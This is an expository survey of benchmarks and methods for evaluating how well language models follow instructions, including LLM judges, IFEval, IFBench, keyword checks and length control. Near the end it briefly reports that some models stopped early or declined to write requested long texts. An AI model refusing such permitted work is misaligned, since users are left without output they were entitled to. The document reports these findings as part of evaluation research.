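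One proposed remedy is to train a new classifier on the tested model's own output. The tested model responds to the prompts the researcher intends to use, a capable language model labels each response according to a written description of the constraint, and the classifier learns from those labels. This way, the classifier is trained on the same kind of text it will judge, and the method works for constraints that have no labeled dataset. But the classifier also learns the labeling model's mistakes, so someone still has to compare the labels with human judgements.

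Badly damaged text is an extreme case of domain shift. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) tested control methods on restaurant reviews that had to have a given sentiment, author gender, cuisine and tense. One method made Llama 3.2 1B produce gibberish, with a perplexity of about 1,181, compared with 43 for a working method. The official classifiers gave this method 41.3%, about chance, on a test set with 39 combinations of the four properties, and 64.2% on a set with a single combination.

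The higher score came from the classifiers' default predictions. They tended to label gibberish as "negative", "male", "present tense" and a cuisine other than American. The single combination was negative, male, American and present tense, so three of the four defaults happened to match. Accuracy was 100% for gender and 5% for cuisine.

CoDI-Eval's average scores are partly protected against this because it requests each label about equally often. Classifiers that always gave the same answers would mark only about 22% of the sentiment instructions and 6% of the topic instructions as satisfied. Scores for individual labels aren't protected, since a classifier that defaults to "neutral" would give any model a high score on neutral text. The risk is greater for strongly steered models, because strong steering can produce gibberish, which current chatbots rarely write when prompted normally.

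### How happy is the text?

A user who asks for "slightly formal" text wants a certain degree of formality, which a yes-or-no check can't measure. A classifier's score is a poor substitute because it measures confidence that a quality is present rather than how strong it is. For example, "I am happy" and "I am ecstatic" could both score 0.99 for joy.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, measured intensity through comparisons. They asked models to answer questions at ten levels of anger, happiness, formality, understandability or conciseness. For conciseness they simply counted words. For the others, GPT-4 looked at pairs of texts and chose the one with more of the property, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two texts have ratings $R_A$ and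 $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A text rated 100 points above another should win 64% of comparisons. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" rates about 860, "I'm quite upset about this" about 1,572 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" about 2,134. To reduce the number of comparisons, the researchers first rated a library of 300 sentences thoroughly, then compared each new text only with library sentences that had similar ratings.

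When the researchers showed people pairs of texts at various distances on the scale, people picked the higher-rated text about as often as the formula predicts. Ratings from GPT-3.5 matched people's choices less well, so the method depends on a good judge.

The next table gives the average error for GPT-4's texts, apparently in steps on the ten-level scale. For the first column of numbers, the researchers tried 20 descriptions of intensity and kept the ten that worked best for GPT-4. For the second, they chose the descriptions using other models. For the third, they used the same ten phrases for every property, from "extremely not" to "extremely".

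| Property | Chosen for GPT-4 | Chosen for other models | Same phrases for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

Ordinary adverbs therefore form a badly spaced scale, and the spacing differs between models. The phrase that brought GPT-4 to level 3 of formality was "Highly Inappropriate", which users are unlikely to guess. Even the tuned descriptions worked only on average. At a given level, GPT-4's answers to different questions typically varied by 1.0 to 1.3 steps, so a single answer could easily miss its target by a whole step.

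Zhou and colleagues also tried representation engineering, a form of activation steering, on three smaller models. They describe prompting as almost as good as this method or relatively better. Their results favor prompting more clearly than that description suggests, since it had the lower average error in 12 of 15 combinations of model and property.

Newer work suggests that models often fall short of the intensity requested. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to respond with a requested valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated it is), each from −1 to 1. They then computed the slope of the measured emotion against the requested emotion. A model that matched every request would have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal, and requests for the maximum valence produced an average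 valence of about 0.19.

The correlation between requested and measured valence was high, at 0.94, but correlation does not depend on scale. A model that always delivered exactly a quarter of what the user asked for would have a perfect correlation of 1. A study of intensity therefore also has to report the slope or the size of the errors.

Kim and Khalid trace the shortfall to training. Their method has the model produce several candidate responses and learn to prefer the one closest to the target, but the candidates were almost never extreme. Requesting extreme emotions more often during training and sampling more varied candidates raised the valence slope to 0.40. Part of the remaining shortfall may come from the measurement, because the program that scored the emotions was trained on mostly neutral text, and such programs tend to predict values near the middle. A second scoring program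 gave the same result, but it could share that tendency, and Kim and Khalid did not ask people whether they perceived the intended intensity.

*SENSESHIFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small test of prompting. GPT-4o-mini wrote positive, negative and neutral story endings, with and without the word "very" in the request. Adding "very" made little difference, all the scores leaned positive, and few were extreme. The scores came from VADER, which relies largely on a list of words with sentiment values, so it may have missed intensity that the story conveyed through events.

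Models can also overshoot. In *GenCtrl* (2026), small models had to write a story at a requested numerical level of formality. After each attempt they were told the level they had reached, and they could try again over five turns. Some still overshot by a wide margin, and one, SmolLM3-3B, was not controllable at all on this task. Larger models came closer to the requested levels. The 2024 study showed no clear trend with model size. Its largest Llama 2 model had a larger error than the smallest on three properties and a smaller error on two.

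Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built an interface that turns a phrase such as "funny" in the user's prompt into a slider, so the user doesn't have to find the right adverb. The slider adjusts the model's token probabilities as the model writes. In a 12-person study, participants reached a target style more precisely with sliders than with prompts alone. They could see each result and adjust the slider, so the method did not have to hit the right level on the first attempt.

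### How far to trust an LLM judge

LLM judges can apply a written criterion that no classifier has been trained on. They agree well with people on some properties, as GPT-4 did on the intensity comparisons, but less closely on others, as Belem and colleagues found for readability.

The choice of judge greatly affects scores. In *ComplexIF*, Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same responses from 14 models on criteria such as tone and persona. A response passed a task only if it met every criterion. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average and by up to 8.7. Twelve models got their highest score from Claude Opus 4.6, and 13 got their lowest from GPT-5.5.

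The judges still ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. A consistently strict judge lowers every model's score, and disagreements about single criteria largely average out over thousands of criteria. Two models can therefore reasonably be compared if the same judge graded both, but 70% from one judge and 77% from another may describe equally good responses.

Rankings are less safe when a judge favors particular models, especially itself. Pombal and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

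$$\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

If a judge wrongly passes 30% of its own failed outputs and 20% of other models', the ratio is 1.5. Dividing by the rate for other models keeps a judge that is equally lenient to everyone from looking biased.

They first used IFEval, where programs determine which responses actually fail. Eleven of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the evidence was statistically clear for only two, and the higher of those two ratios was 1.30, for Qwen3 235B. The effect was far stronger on a programming benchmark, where GPT-5's ratio was about 20. A fixed yes-or-no criterion therefore doesn't remove the bias, even when the right answer is a matter of fact.

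The test of soft criteria used HealthBench, a medical chat benchmark that includes criteria on communication. No program can supply the right answers for these criteria, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges from different model families. Six of the 12 judges clearly favored themselves, with GPT-5 again highest at 1.54. Four, including both Llama models, were clearly harsher on themselves than on unrelated models. The bias changed GPT-5's overall score by about 4 points and the small Gemma 3 4B's by almost 11. These figures probably understate the bias somewhat, because the reference panel included models related to the judges being tested.

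Criteria on communication were among the most susceptible to self-preference, while those on following explicit instructions were among the least. Tests of tone resemble the communication criteria, so they are probably susceptible too. On IFEval, a panel of judges from several model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. For a test of tone, the minimum precaution is to avoid using a model as the only judge of its own responses.

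Style appears to contribute to self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting different models' responses in the same style reduced it. This remedy works for tests of factual accuracy but not for tests of tone, because rewriting would remove the property the judge should assess.

### Dividing the work between code and a judge

Many requests mix soft constraints with hard ones, and a judge asked for a single verdict can overlook a wrong word count in a text with the right tone. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built NSVIF, a checker that tests each constraint separately. A language model splits the instruction into constraints and writes a logical formula for how they combine, such as "A and either B or C". It then writes code to check each hard constraint and a short judging prompt for each soft one. A logic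 solver combines the results into a verdict and reports which constraint failed.

They tested it on VIFBench, a set of 820 instructions and responses with known verdicts, 48% of which are passes. Every instruction has at least one hard and one soft constraint, and the soft constraints are always about tone or topic. The main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the checker's passes that are correct) and recall (the share of good responses that it passes). All the checkers below used GPT-4.1.

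| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 52.9% | 99.5% | 69.1% |
| Judge with several roles that debate | 73.9% | 84.7% | 78.9% |
| NSVIF without code for hard constraints | 80.9% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| NSVIF | 94.2% | 95.4% | 94.8% |

The plain judge passed 81% of the bad responses. Its F1 of 69.1% is barely better than the 64.6% a checker would get by approving everything. Splitting the instruction into parts and combining the results with logic raised the score to 84.0%, and using code for the hard constraints added almost 11 more points.

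Much of this improvement concerns word counts and similar rules. NSVIF still uses a language model to judge tone and topic, and wrong verdicts on them caused 12 of the 18 cases in which it rejected a good response. Su and colleagues chose tone and topic because they found them the least subjective of the soft constraints, so results would probably be worse for humor or clarity. The VIFBench results therefore support judging each soft constraint separately, but they don't show that a judge can be trusted on the harder ones.

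The division also depends on the model recognizing which constraints are soft. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 instructions. It often treated a topic as a hard constraint and wrote code that only looked for a keyword, such as "education". With that model, NSVIF's F1 fell to 37.3%, below the 66.6% the same model achieved as a plain judge.

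## Checking keywords and other rule-based constraints

A verifier is only as good as the rule behind it. For keywords, someone has to decide what counts as the same word. In CoDI-Eval, Chen and colleagues reduce every word in the response and in the keyword list to its lemma, the form under which a dictionary lists it. "Jumped" becomes "jump", and "met" becomes "meet". They then convert everything to lower case and look for matches. A verifier built this way looks roughly like this:

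```
contains(text, keyword):
    found = lowercase(lemma(w)) for every word w in text
    return lowercase(lemma(keyword)) is in found

passes(text, required, pairs, forbidden):
    return contains(text, k) for every k in required
       and contains(text, a) or contains(text, b) for every pair (a, b)
       and not contains(text, f) for every f in forbidden
```

### Inflected, hidden and quoted words

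Two simpler rules are to search for the keyword as a string of letters, or to accept only the exact whole word. All three rules make mistakes, on different texts:

| Keyword | Text | String of letters | Whole word | Lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | Two trains were late | found | missed | found |
| buy | He bought a ticket | missed | missed | found |
| train | The strain showed | found | missed | missed |
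| perform | A great performance | found | missed | missed |
| train | She trains at the gym | found | missed | found |

Matching lemmas handles inflected forms and ignores "train" inside "strain". It misses "performance", which is a separate dictionary entry, though many users would accept it. It also accepts the gym sentence for a user who had railways in mind, because it doesn't take meaning into account. Lemmatizers, the programs that find the lemmas, also make mistakes. "Saw" could be a form of "see" or a tool, and the lemmatizer has to use context to choose between them.

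A string search for "train" also matches "strain". A response that contains "strain" but not "train" will therefore wrongly pass when the user has required the word "train" and wrongly fail when the user has banned it.

A keyword check can also fail a reply that only mentions a banned word. One CoDI-Eval instruction bans the word "greet". Instead of writing the sentence, LLaMA2-13B-chat commented on one, explaining that it used other words "instead of 'greet'". The verifier finds the banned word and fails the answer, which is correct if the whole reply counts as the output. But if a model writes a good sentence and then adds a note that it has avoided "greet", the check still fails the reply, even though a user who copies only the sentence gets text that meets the constraint.

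A text with a list of the keywords pasted at the end satisfies all three rules, because it contains the words. An evaluator could require each keyword to appear in a different sentence, but that adds a new constraint, and a model could meet it with a series of pointless sentences. Evaluators have to measure separately whether the answer is useful.

### Coverage and complete success

Half of CoDI-Eval's 1,000 keyword instructions only require certain words to be included. The other 500 also ban a word and allow a choice between two. To make these, Chen and colleagues picked two of the required keywords and had GPT-3.5-turbo suggest a substitute for each. They banned one substitute and made the other an alternative to its keyword. The banned word is therefore usually close in meaning to a required one, which makes it easy to use by mistake. Sometimes the procedure bans a word that the same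 instruction allows, as in a sample that allows "paper or document" and bans "document".

The instruction that bans "greet" also requires "athlete", either "jump" or "leap", "meet", and "perform". Chen and colleagues print six models' answers. The table shows which words in each answer match by lemma.

| Model | athlete | jump or leap | meet | perform | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | athlete | jump | meet | perform | 4 of 4 |
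| Vicuna-7B | athlete | jump, leap | meet | perform | 4 of 4 |
| Alpaca-7B | athlete | jumped | meet | none | 3 of 4 |
| Vicuna-13B | none | leapt | met | none | 2 of 4 |
| ChatGLM-6B | athletes | jump, leaping | none | none | 2 of 4 |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | athlete's | jump, leap | none | none | 2 of 4 |

Coverage is the share of required keywords that appear, here 17 of 24, or 71%. Complete success is the share of answers that meet every part of the instruction, here two of six, or 33%. Coverage gives partial credit to answers that miss some keywords, which helps when comparing weak models. Complete success is closer to what a user needs when every keyword matters.

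The matching rule also affects the result. Alpaca-7B wrote "performance", so a string search would pass its answer and raise complete success to 50%. Vicuna-7B copied the phrase "jump or leap" into its sentence. The sentence passes if the rule is at least one of the two words, as in the pseudocode, and fails if the rule is exactly one. Chen and colleagues describe the task as selecting between two keywords, which suggests exactly one, but "or" in ordinary English allows both.

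ChatGPT's scores of 80.1% on CoDI-Eval and 97.3% in the study by Sun and colleagues are compatible because the first measures complete success and the second measures keyword coverage. A model that includes each keyword 97.3% of the time, independently of the others, will include all the keywords in a set of four about 90% of the time ($0.973^4 \approx 0.90$). The banned words and choices in CoDI-Eval could account for much of the remaining gap.

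On the full set of keyword instructions, GPT-4 scored 86.2%, GPT-3.5-turbo 80.1% and the best open model, Qwen-72B-chat, 73.1%. These results from 2023 and 2024 are now outdated, and they were also sensitive to settings. When Chen and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1, GPT-3.5-turbo fell to 72.1% and LLaMA2-13B-chat rose from 68.3% to 70.9%, which reduced the gap between them from almost 12 points to about one.

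### IFEval and its four scores

Keywords are one of many things a program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 25 types of what they call verifiable instructions and built IFEval from them. The types fall into nine groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a certain number of times |
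| Length | 4 | Write a certain number of paragraphs |
| Format | 6 | Put the whole answer in JSON |
| Letter case | 3 | Use no capital letters |
| Content markers | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request, then answer it |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in a given language |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

To make the 541 prompts, the researchers added one to three of these instructions to a basic task, such as writing an essay. They then used a language model to find and remove prompts with conflicting instructions, such as writing five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to rephrase the rest. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

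Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions are perfectly verifiable. Suppose an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last part in bold. In Markdown, a common way of marking up plain text, bold adds asterisks, so an exact comparison fails. They therefore check every response in two ways. Strict checking applies the rule to the response as it stands. Loose checking also tries edited versions, made by removing asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") or the last line (often "Hope it helps."). With all combinations of these edits, and the original, there are eight versions. For a response $r$ and a constraint $c$,

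$$\text{loose}(r, c) = \max_{t}\ \text{strict}(t(r), c)$$

where $t$ runs over the eight ways of editing, and a check is worth 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The constraint is met if any version meets it.

Each kind of checking produces two scores. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the model's responses satisfy, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response satisfies every constraint.

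Suppose a test has three prompts. One asks for a note about a lost cat that contains "reward", has no commas and ends with "Thank you for looking." The model replies:

```
Sure, here is your note:
Our gray cat Milo went missing near the station on Monday.
We are offering a reward for his safe return.
**Thank you for looking.**
```

Under the strict check, the response passes the "reward" constraint but fails the comma constraint because of the comma after "Sure", and the ending constraint because of the asterisks at the end. The loose check removes the first line, which contains the comma, and the asterisks, which fixes the ending. Another prompt requires an all-lowercase poem containing "harbor", and the model includes the word but capitalizes every line. The last prompt requires exactly five bullet points, and the model writes five.

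| Prompt | Constraints | Pass strict check | Pass loose check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cat | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Harbor poem | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bullet points | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Instruction-level accuracy** | | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| **Prompt-level accuracy** | | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

The same three replies can therefore score between 33% and 83%. In practice the spread is smaller. When the researchers tested GPT-4 in November 2023, it scored 76.89% at prompt level and 83.57% at instruction level with strict checking. With loose checking, it scored 79.30% and 85.37%. Switching between prompt and instruction level changed the score more than switching between strict and loose checking, so two published IFEval scores are comparable only if they use the same level and the same type of checking.

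Loose checking can also pass responses that break the constraint. If a banned word appears only in the last line of a poem, deleting that line before checking hides the violation. Zhou and colleagues warn that something similar happens with word limits, and they treat the loose scores as a supplement to the strict ones.

### Why IFBench uses new constraint types

By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models overfit to its 25 constraint types, meaning that they have learned to follow those constraints better than constraints in general. Training on the same constraints could cause this. Nvidia, for instance, made training data for Nemotron-4 340B by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list, according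 to the model's technical report.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test models on constraints they had probably not practiced. It has 58 new types:

| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 14 | Put an emoji at the end of every sentence |
| Words | 13 | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Custom | 11 | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order |
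| Count | 9 | Mention at least a given number of different people |
| Ratio | 5 | Write two statements for every question |
| Sentence | 3 | Put a keyword in a particular sentence |
| Copy | 3 | Copy a given span of words from the prompt |

Some of the constraint types came from people who described ones they had tried with language models. The researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, and kept only those that a short Python function could check. They attached one or two constraints to each task. The custom types are already complete requests, but the other tasks came from unreleased parts of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. People checked that each constraint suited its task. The test has 300 prompts, with both strict and loose scores.

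In a version with several turns, the model also sees an answer to the task and has to rewrite it to meet the constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers had trained on single-turn constraints, scored 71.7% on rewriting, compared with 45.9% when it had to do the task and meet the constraint in a single turn. The base version, given the same training, scored 50.0% on rewriting and 55.8% in a single turn, so separating the constraint from the task does not always help.

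### The evidence for overfitting

The simplest evidence that models struggle with unfamiliar constraints is the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores. Tülu 3 8B, an open chat model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. But IFBench's creators also chose its constraints to be challenging. Using only words whose lengths are prime numbers would be harder than avoiding commas even for a model that had practiced neither, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

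The IFBench researchers also trained models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt, a verifier scores them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The training data covered another 29 new constraint types, called IFTrain, plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the IFEval types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many were added. The tests were equally difficult throughout, so practice on IFEval's types must have improved IFEval scores more than it improved the general ability to follow constraints.

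Even the numbers in a constraint mattered. For instance, models trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with limits of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than models trained on the test range. This may be overfitting, or staying under 40 sentences may be so easy that models learn little from it.

The next table shows the results of the full training. For Tülu 3 8B, the researchers started from a version that had not gone through the last stage of its original training, so its starting scores are lower than the finished model's.

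| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, intermediate version (chat) | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (chat) | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | – | 88.2% | – | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | – | 87.8% | – | 53.7% |

Training raised both scores, so practice on some constraints carries over to others. But the models that started as chat models scored higher on IFEval and clearly lower on IFBench than those that started as base models. The comparison between Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B is especially informative because Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone choosing between them by IFEval score would pick the one that is worse at unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the base models' better generalization to reasoning, because they trained these models to think before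 answering.

The constraints in IFBench are unfamiliar to varying degrees. One type, which puts a keyword at an exact position in an exact sentence, is also in IFTrain. Others are similar to ones in IFTrain. For example, IFTrain has a constraint to include one palindrome, and IFBench has one to include ten. IFBench also repeats an IFEval type, "Answer with one of the following options", almost word for word, adding only a ban on explanations. These overlaps probably inflate the trained models' IFBench scores a little, but they can't explain why those scores stayed so far below the IFEval scores.

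Goldstein and colleagues found that training on IFTrain barely improved scores on LIFT, a test with a different design in which many of the constraints concern content. This result gives more reason to doubt how well such training generalizes.

### What the two tests can still distinguish

The strongest models now score too close to the maximum on IFEval for it to rank them. On the LLM Stats leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, the best open model was Qwen3.5-27B, with 95.0%. It is small enough to run on a single large graphics card, yet it scored about the same as GPT-5, for which Dong and colleagues measured 95.9%. At 95%, a model fails about 27 of the 541 prompts, and a difference of one percentage point is five or six prompts. IFEval can still show whether a small model improves during training, or which type of constraint it fails.

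IFBench scores have spread out more. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, published results in May from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models:

| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5 Haiku | 54.3–58.6% |

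Scores on IFBench cluster by developer, and models rank differently than they do on general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index, yet it scored more than 24 points below Grok 4.20 on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says this is because most labs don't train for complex instruction following, which rarely improves as a by-product of training for coding or tool use. If he is right, an IFBench score largely reflects what a developer chose to train for. A high score could come from training on constraints like those in IFTrain, which anyone can download, and an outsider can't distinguish this from a more general skill.

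In the same article, Jackson said that IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index "due to saturation", saying that it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough. This seems inconsistent with the gaps in the table, unless newer models had closed them. The top scores have stopped changing, though. In late 2026, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page was 83.3%, for Grok 4.3 at a medium reasoning setting, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. The newest flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not in the top three, so they either scored lower or had not been tested.

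The differences among those three leaders are too small to rank them. Artificial Analysis uses 294 of the prompts and runs each five times, so 0.4 points is about one prompt. If we treat the prompts as a sample of all the constraints one might set, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. A 20-point gap between developers is far larger than that error. We can therefore still use IFBench to identify a model that is weak at unusual constraints, but not to determine which of the strong models is best.

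It is unclear why the best scores have stalled near 83%. Some constraints may be too hard for current models, and others may have faulty checking functions. It is easy to make mistakes in a function that decides whether sentences have "more alliterative words than the previous one" or whether a word has an odd number of syllables. Auditing the prompts that every leading model fails would help show how much each problem contributes.

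### Constraints that users seldom state

Verifiers have strong practical advantages over LLM judges. They cost almost nothing to run, and Chen and colleagues describe their whole evaluation as free and fast, apart from the toxicity scores, which take a few hours. Anyone can rerun a verifier on the same answers and get the same result, and can read its code to see exactly what it counts.

One objection to rule-based checking is that it limits tests to constraints a program can verify. Zhou and colleagues chose their 25 types because they thought them "either easy to verify or common in real-world applications", so a type could qualify just by being easy to verify. One of their sample prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. Few people would set that limit, and the sample answer needs only about ten words. Pyatkin and colleagues, whose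 constraints include writing every fifth word in French, acknowledge that their constraints may seem "unnatural or contrived" and that many constraints users set in practice have no easily verifiable answer.

Ai2 answers that IFBench's prompts come from real conversations, and Jackson finds them closer to real use than those in earlier tests. Both points apply to the tasks but not to the constraints, which the researchers added afterwards. For example, adding a rule that no two consecutive words may start with the same letter doesn't make a real request for help with a cover letter more realistic.

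There is less evidence about what people actually ask for. Pyatkin and colleagues cite two collections of real requests, WildChat and the 2025 *WildIFEval*, to support the claim that users naturally put constraints in their prompts. This shows that constraints are common, but not that the ones in IFBench are. Ai2's own examples of everyday requests are a three-sentence summary, a rewrite in a casual tone, and an answer that includes one word and avoids another. A program can check the number of sentences and the two words, but not the casual tone. Verifiable constraints therefore overlap with what users want, but mostly in simple cases, which current models already handle well. A benchmark could weight each type of constraint by how often real users state it, but neither IFEval nor IFBench does this.

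Contrived constraints can be a good test of whether a model responds to instructions, because ordinary answers rarely meet them by chance. A model would almost never use only words of prime length unless asked, so nearly every success on that constraint is due to the instruction. In contrast, almost any answer would meet the ice-rink limit even if the prompt didn't mention it. But results on contrived constraints are weaker evidence of how well a model follows the instructions people usually give. Someone who wants a model for three-sentence summaries would learn more from its results on sentence-count constraints than from its overall IFBench score.

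## Checking length

A program can count words without judgement, but a request for "100 words" can mean exactly 100, about 100, at least 100 or no more than 100. CoDI-Eval has 200 instructions for each of five types of length request, and a response passes if its length falls inside the matching interval. The table shows the intervals that Chen and colleagues chose for a request of $n$ words, how often GPT-3.5-turbo passed, and whether a 94-word text passes when the user asks for 100 words.

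| Request | Accepted lengths | GPT-3.5-turbo | The 94-word text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | $[n, n]$ | 6% | Fails |
| Around | $[0.9n, 1.1n]$ | 37% | Passes (90 to 110) |
| Between two numbers | The range in the request | 58% | Fails if the range is 95 to 105 |
| At most | $[1, n]$ | 76% | Passes |
| At least | $[n, \infty)$ | 98% | Fails |

The same 94-word text passes two of the tests and fails three. It would have passed three if the user had asked for between 90 and 110 words.

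GPT-3.5-turbo's average of 55% depends heavily on the mix of requests. It would have scored about 22% on a benchmark with only "exactly" and "around", and 87% on one with only "at most" and "at least". The 98% for "at least" is probably partly due to the targets never exceeding 200 words, since chat models often write that much without being asked.

A 10% margin allows fewer lengths when the target is shorter. A target of around 100 words allows 21 lengths, but a target of around 8 words allows only exactly 8, because 7 and 9 fall outside the interval from 7.2 to 8.8. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) uses the same margin in its grading instructions. It treats "less than" as strict, so a text of exactly 100 words fails "less than 100 words", although it would pass "at most 100" on CoDI-Eval.

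### Measuring the size of the error

A 99-word text and a 30-word text both fail a request for exactly 100 words, though the first is nearly right. Error measures record the difference. If $L_i$ is the requested length of text $i$ and $\hat{L}_i$ its actual length, the mean absolute error and mean squared error over $N$ texts are

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat{L}_i - L_i|, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{L}_i - L_i)^2$$

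Mean squared error gives large misses much more weight than mean absolute error does. For misses of 2 and 10 words, the mean absolute error is 6 and the mean squared error is 52. Neither measure adjusts for the target length, although a miss of 6 words matters more in a 10-word slogan than in a 1,000-word essay.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, therefore divide the error by the target. Their Length Deviation is

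$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{\hat{L} - L}{L}$$

The 94-word text has a deviation of −6%. Averaging deviations can be misleading, because an empty text (−100%) and one of double length (+100%) cancel out. Taking absolute values prevents that, but a few extremely long texts can still inflate the average. Suri-I-ORPO, a model trained to write long texts, had an average deviation of 2,142% when the target was 16 words.

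Their second measure, the Length Score, converts the deviation to a scale from 0 to 100. For requests of exactly $L$ words, it is

$$\mathrm{LS} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5\,\mathrm{LD}} & \text{if } \mathrm{LD} < 0 \\ 100\,e^{-2\,\mathrm{LD}} & \text{if } \mathrm{LD} \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

The 94-word text scores 74 and a 106-word text scores 89. Zhang and colleagues made the formula more lenient towards long texts because a user can cut extra words more easily than supply missing ones. That suits a first draft, but not a web form that rejects anything over its limit. For "at most" and "at least", every text on the permitted side of the limit scores 100. (The paper's worked example gives a text 50% over the target 22.3 points, while the formula gives 36.8, so one of them must be a slip.)

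A model can get a decent Length Score while almost never producing the exact length requested. A text scores 60 if it is about 10% too short or 26% too long. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on the "exactly" requests in LIFEBENCH. The model scored 62.9 on average but produced the exact length only 4.5% of the time.

Programs can also count the same text differently. Zhan and colleagues split text at spaces, which makes "Five low-cost, family-friendly hotels" four words. LIFEBENCH's pattern for English matches unbroken runs of letters, digits and apostrophes, which makes it six. The difference hardly matters for an essay, but it can change whether a response meets an exact word count.

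### LIFEBENCH from 16 to 8,192 words

LIFEBENCH has 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, covering open questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing. Each task appears with ten target lengths, which double from 16 to 8,192, and three kinds of request ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), making 10,800 prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested 26 models, the newest from early 2025. The table gives Length Scores for "equal to" requests, and the last column averages all ten targets.

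| Model | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 55.4 | 32.8 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 38.1 |

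The other 21 models all averaged below 60, and no model scored above 40 at both 4,096 and 8,192 words.

GPT-4o's scores drop sharply when the requested length rises from 1,024 to 2,048 words. Its average deviation was 43% at 2,048 words, 70% at 4,096 and 86% at 8,192. If nearly all the responses that missed the target were too short, GPT-4o wrote roughly 1,200 words on average at each of these three lengths.

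The prompt's wording made a large difference for o3-mini. When asked for a length "equal to" 8,192 words, it deviated by 66%, which implies texts of about 2,800 words, shorter than the ones it wrote when the target was 4,096. When asked for at least 8,192 words, it averaged 7,200 or more. Its low score under "equal to" therefore doesn't measure the longest text it can produce. Some models also stopped early or declined to write the text at all. On average, these evasions made up more than 10% of responses at 8,192 words.

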